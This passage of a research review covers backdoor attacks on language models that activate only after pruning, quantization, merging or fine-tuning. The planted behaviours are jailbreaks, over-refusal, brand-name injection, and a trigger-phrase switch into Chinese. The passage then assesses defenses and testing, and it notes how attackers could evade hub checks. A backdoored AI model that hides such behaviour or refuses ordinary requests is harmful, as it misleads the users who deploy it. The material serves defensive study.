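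### What the combined attack costs

The attack makes some of the published models noticeably worse. The jailbreak and backdoor versions of Llama kept about 91% of the original's performance on the five benchmarks. The content injection version lost nothing on average, and the Qwen3 versions kept 94% to 99%. The backdoor version of Llama fell from 63.4 to 47.6 on HumanEval, the programming test. Zhan and colleagues write that comparing benchmark scores would not easily identify an attacked model, but a drop of nearly sixteen points would at least make many users choose another one.

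The published models can also show the malicious behavior before any transformation. The paper reports an ASR of no more than 6% at this stage, which is true of the two main models. In the additional results, however, the content injection version of Qwen2.5-7B inserted the brand name into 7% of its answers before it was transformed, while the original model never did.

An attacker could probably improve on these results by combining methods. When the researchers started from a Llama that already contained planted outliers, the content injection ASR rose from 47% to 91% under Wanda at 20% and from 17% to 94% under 4-bit GPTQ, but the ASR after simple merging fell from 100% to 43%.

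### Trigger phrases and fine-tuning

In the backdoor version, the model is meant to misbehave only after a transformation and only when the prompt contains the phrase. Before transformation, the phrase has almost no effect. Afterwards, the model usually still answers ordinary prompts in English, so a user who tests the compressed model without knowing the phrase would probably find nothing wrong. After NF4 quantization, the attacked Llama answered in Chinese 95% of the time with the phrase and never without it. Sometimes a model also switched to Chinese without the phrase, as Phi-4-mini did for 45% of such prompts under AWQ.

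The attack can also be activated by compression methods it was not trained for. The researchers applied six other methods to the content injection version of Llama, and five of them produced an ASR of at least 96%. One of the five was SliceGPT, a structured method that removes rows and columns from the weight matrices. The sixth, LLM-Pruner, is also a structured method, but it produced an ASR of 15%. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a more general sensitivity to changes in its weights.

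Even ordinary fine-tuning can activate the attack. The researchers trained two attacked Llama models further on harmless data, either WikiText or CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions and answers. After 100 steps on WikiText, the attack success rate (ASR) was 71% for content injection and 93% for the backdoor. After 1,500 steps, the rates were still 46% and 88%. Training on CodeAlpaca never triggered content injection, and the backdoor's ASR peaked at 14% before falling back to zero. The researchers tested only these two datasets and leave open which kinds of data reliably activate the attack.

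## Which defenses have been tried and how far they work

A user who prunes a model still has the original, which behaves well. Most proposed defenses use the original, by trying to preserve its behavior during pruning, restoring what pruning removed, or comparing the two versions. Egashira and colleagues tested several such defenses on their jailbreak models and found none that works reliably. As of early December 2026, no later paper appears to have tested a defense against their attack, although researchers have published defenses against related attacks.

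### Calibrating on refusals

A user who worries about jailbreaks can replace the usual calibration data with harmful questions and refusals. The researchers built 512 such samples, each with five questions and their refusals. The table shows how this changes the jailbreak ASR (in percent) at 50% sparsity. The last two columns show a different defense, which restores 5% of the weights after pruning.

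| Pruning method and model | No defense | Calibration on refusals | True repair set restored | Guessed repair set restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, Llama | 36.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| SparseGPT, OLMo | 89.3 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 54.7 |
| SparseGPT, Qwen | 86.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 34.0 |
| Wanda, Llama | 92.3 | 93.3 | 1.3 | 35.7 |
| Wanda, OLMo | 80.7 | 86.7 | 5.0 | 71.0 |
| Wanda, Qwen | 93.0 | 90.3 | 14.0 | 75.3 |

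Calibrating on refusals nearly eliminated the attack under SparseGPT but lowered the benchmark average by 3 to 4 points. It made little difference under Wanda, where the attack success rate rose slightly for two of the three models.

Wanda uses the calibration text only to choose which weights to delete. The weights in the repair set score low on almost any text, so Wanda deletes them whether the text comes from Wikipedia or from a list of refusals. SparseGPT also uses the text to adjust the surviving weights. When the text consists of refusals, the layer outputs that SparseGPT tries to preserve include the effect of the repair, so it probably moves much of this effect into the surviving weights. Egashira and colleagues also suggest this adjustment step as a possible reason.

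The test somewhat favored the defense because the refusals came from the same dataset the researchers had used to build the attack, and a real user would probably have different examples. The researchers also did not report how often the recalibrated models refused harmless questions. SparseGPT had already caused such refusals in one attacked Llama.

Choosing unusual calibration data without a particular threat in mind is much less effective. The researchers pruned the attacked Qwen models using GSM8K's math problems or Open Platypus, a collection of reasoning tasks. Under Wanda, the attack success rate stayed above 70% for all three behaviors at every sparsity. Under SparseGPT at 50%, Open Platypus lowered the rate from 86.7% to 55.0% for jailbreak, from 67.8% to 28.3% for over-refusal and from 62.1% to 30.7% for content injection, while GSM8K had almost no effect. Under SparseGPT 2:4, however,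 the jailbreak rate rose from 50.7% to 54.3% with Open Platypus.

### Putting the repair back

Users could also prune slightly less and keep the weights that hold the repair. To test this, the researchers pruned half the weights and then restored 5%, for a final sparsity of 45%. When they restored exactly the weights the attacker had used for the repair, the attack success rate fell to 14.0% or less in all six cases.

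A user would not normally know which weights those are, because the attacker chose them using the clean model's scores. The researchers therefore also tried restoring the 5% of weights that scored lowest in the attacked model. This was much less effective, especially under Wanda. Repair training had raised the scores of the weights the attacker chose, so many of them probably no longer ranked in the lowest 5%. The method still helped in some cases, cutting the ASR for Qwen under SparseGPT from 86.7% to 34.0%.

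If the release is a fine-tuned version of a public model, a user might guess better by computing the scores on that public model. The attacker would have started from the same scores, apart from differences caused by the sample text. The user could also compare the two sets of weights directly. The ETH attack leaves nearly half the weights unchanged, so the user could pick out the low-scoring weights that did change and exempt them from pruning.

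No experiment supports either idea. An attacker could defeat the direct comparison by adding tiny random changes to every weight. Both ideas also fail if the attacker made the original model or hides which model they started from. The combined attack by Zhan and colleagues has no separate repair set to restore.

### Training or quantizing the pruned model

At the time of the ETH study, vLLM's tools also let users train a pruned model further while keeping the deleted weights at zero. The researchers tried this on the jailbreak version of Qwen after 2:4 pruning. Training on general instructions improved its benchmark scores but did not stop the harmful answers. When they mixed in an equal amount of harmful questions answered with refusals, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to nearly zero within five training steps. Benchmark scores improved about as much as with general instructions alone.

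This defense was the most practical one the researchers tested, but the user has to know which behavior to remove. Training on refusals is an obvious precaution against jailbreaks, but it would not teach a model to stop mentioning a brand, and it could make over-refusal worse. General instruction data might work better against those two behaviors because it shows normal answers to harmless questions, but the researchers tested only the jailbreak. Further training is also risky because harmless data can activate the combined attack.

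Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, found that targeted training also works against a quantization attack. They hid the attack in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specializes a model for a task such as content moderation. With this adapter, the model made correct decisions until the user quantized it, and then made wrong ones on topics the attacker chose. After quantization, training the adapter on up to 256 correctly labeled examples cut the average ASR from 75–99% to less than 6% on all three tasks. The user needs trusted labels and has to repeat the training for each quantization setup.

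Quantizing the pruned model left all three behaviors largely intact. After 8-bit or 4-bit quantization, the attack success rate (ASR) of Qwen models pruned to 2:4 sparsity was between 85% and 128% of its previous level. With SparseGPT pruning, 4-bit quantization with GPTQ raised the jailbreak ASR from 50.7% to 64.7%.

### Defenses designed for related attacks

Three defenses from 2026 address similar attacks, but none covers pruning-activated attacks on language models. Logit-Margin Repulsion defends image classifiers against pruning-activated attacks, while QVec and ReQOR defend language models against attacks activated by quantization.

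In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues defend image classifiers against backdoors, which usually push pictures into one particular class. They first train the classifier to misclassify a few clean images. This weakens the normal features faster than the backdoor, so the model increasingly predicts the attacker's class, which shows the defenders which class it is. They then retrain the model so that, on clean images from other classes, the attacker's class scores much lower than the highest-scoring other class. Finally, they delete the features most closely tied to the attacker's class and briefly retrain the model.

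Logit-Margin Repulsion has been tested on the pruning backdoor that Tian and colleagues designed for image classifiers. With 50% pruning, it cut the attack success rate from 99.99% to 1.54% and raised accuracy on clean images from 81.7% to 84.1%. Some older defenses also did fairly well, and the best cut the attack success rate to 4.7%. But EFRAP and LACPDA, which were designed for quantization backdoors, left it above 99%, so a defense that works against quantization backdoors may not work against pruning ones. Logit-Margin Repulsion would be hard to apply to a language model that writes free text, because a jailbreak or a refusal can take many forms and does not correspond to a single class.

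QVec comes from Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*. It treats the change that quantization makes to the weights as a direction leading towards the malicious behavior, and moves the weights the opposite way before quantizing:

W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W)

Here W is the original set of weights, Q(W) is the quantized set, and α controls the size of the correction. If a format stores only whole numbers, a weight of 1.6 rounds up to 2, a change of 0.4. With α at 0.3, QVec first lowers the weight by 0.12 to 1.48, which rounds down to 1. In Gemma-2B, QVec reduced content injection under 8-bit quantization from 92.9% to 0.07%. Over-refusal under FP4 fell from 60.7% to 10.3%.

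The same formula would probably do little against pruning. Wanda and magnitude pruning change a deleted weight from w to 0, so QVec would first scale it to 1.3w. The user's software would then delete it anyway, unless the larger magnitude lifted its score above the cutoff. Choosing α also depends partly on checking which value best suppresses the attack, and users can't check that if they don't know what to look for.

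ReQOR, by Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, needs no information about the attack. The user runs 50 harmless prompts through the quantized model. At each layer, ReQOR gives the same input to the original and quantized versions and records how their outputs differ. It then finds the main directions of these differences and adds a correction that restores the original output along them:

f_repaired(z) = f_quantized(z) + P(f_original(z) − f_quantized(z))

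Here z is the layer's input, and P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. Restoring 32 directions per layer adds about 3% to the quantized model's memory, while restoring all the observed directions adds about 74%.

Seo and colleagues tested ReQOR on four language models against three range-based quantization attacks. The full version brought the average attack success rate below 4% in most settings, though over-refusal in one small Qwen model stayed at 11.3%. Against the outlier attack, the full version reduced the success rate from 68.2% to 0.3%, the 32-direction version reduced it to 6.9%, and QVec left it at 65.6%. QVec suppressed the range-based attacks but lowered MMLU scores by 5 to 11 points, whereas ReQOR slightly improved the quantized models' scores.

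ReQOR looks more likely than QVec to carry over to pruning. The difference between the original and pruned versions of a layer includes the deleted repair, so the correction could restore it. But pruning half the weights also causes large ordinary errors, which might take up most of the directions the correction restores. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who design around the defense, for example by making the differences hard to see on harmless prompts.

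Adding random noise to the weights is the simplest baseline in these studies. In ReQOR's tests, the right amount of noise kept the attack success rate of the range-based attacks at or below 11%. But the combined attack uses noise in training to imitate quantization, so a user who adds noise as a precaution might activate it.

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) derives how much a network's weights must change before its output can change. Compression that changes the weights by less than this amount cannot activate a backdoor. Deleting a fifth or half of a language model's weights probably changes the model far too much for this guarantee to apply. The paper also reports that pruning can activate backdoors in large language models.

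### Testing the pruned model

The simplest remedy is to test the model in the form in which it will run, as Tian and colleagues recommended for image classifiers. The tester does not need to know how the attack works, and the method covers pruning, quantization and merging. Testing only detects the problem, but the user can then discard the model.

A small test is enough to detect behaviors that appear on ordinary prompts. If the pruned model misbehaves on a share p of such prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent prompts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 20%, twenty prompts give a 99% chance. In the main ETH experiments, magnitude pruning at 20% sparsity produced an attack success rate of at least 61.5% in all fifteen attacked models, and Wanda at 50% sparsity produced at least 80.7%.

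The tester still has to recognize the behavior. A standard safety test would catch a jailbreak, but it might miss a brand name that keeps appearing in otherwise good answers. Comparing the original and pruned models' answers to the same prompts would make such a change easier to spot.

Li and colleagues tested a version of this comparison on their adapters. They sorted test questions into groups by correct answer, with 60 questions per group, and ran the adapter on them before and after quantization. They rejected the adapter if the share of answers that changed from right to wrong exceeded a set tolerance in any group. This caught the attacked adapters in 99% to 100% of trials across three tasks and five quantization methods. The false alarm rate was zero in 13 of the 15 combinations of task and method and at most 4% in the other two.

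Those trials used only the quantization setups that the researchers had used to train the attack. The tolerance was 12.5% for content moderation but 50% for the other two tasks. Under one GPTQ setup not used in that training, an attacked adapter for choosing software functions picked the one the attacker wanted on only 32.8% of targeted requests, so it could pass a 50% tolerance. A lower tolerance would catch more attacks but also reject more harmless adapters.

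A similar audit for pruning would have to account for the harm pruning does to the safety of untampered models. Wanda 2:4 raised even the clean Llama's jailbreak ASR from 7.3% to 29.3%, so a rise alone does not prove that someone tampered with the model. The cause matters less to a user who only wants a safe model, since the rise is a good reason not to deploy it either way.

Testing the pruned model can still miss behavior that also requires a secret phrase. Without the phrase, the backdoored Llama in Zhan and colleagues' experiments answered in Chinese only 1% of the time after 20% magnitude pruning, and never after 20% Wanda pruning. Running more ordinary prompts would not help much, because the behavior rarely appears without the phrase. The tester could run a conventional backdoor detector on the pruned model, where the backdoor is active, but neither ETH paper tests this.

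### Who could run the tests

Users are best placed to test the exact model they will deploy, since only they know the pruning method, sparsity and calibration data. But many people who run models on their own machines have no safety test set, and may not think they need one after reading the hub's report. Companies that already test models before deployment could run the same tests after pruning.

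Model hubs could protect many users at once by pruning each upload in a few common ways and repeating safety tests. Even one well-chosen pruning setting would probably catch the original ETH attack. But a hub cannot cover every setup, and an attacker who knows which ones it uses can plan around them. Zhan and colleagues trained a Llama model to misbehave only after merging. Its attack success rate was 100% after a simple merge and 0% after Wanda pruning or NF4 quantization, so a hub that tested only pruned and quantized copies would have approved it. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that checking a model across several compression schemes does not close the gap between the certified model and the deployed one.

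Makers of pruning tools could fill part of that gap, because their software handles both versions of the model and has access to the user's settings. A tool could run a standard set of harmful and harmless prompts before and after pruning, show the user where the answers changed, and warn that earlier safety results no longer apply. Calibration-based tools already run hundreds of text samples through the model, so a short test would add little work. Tools that use SparseGPT could also include refusals in their default calibration data, though the ETH results suggest this would reduce accuracy somewhat and would not help users who choose Wanda.
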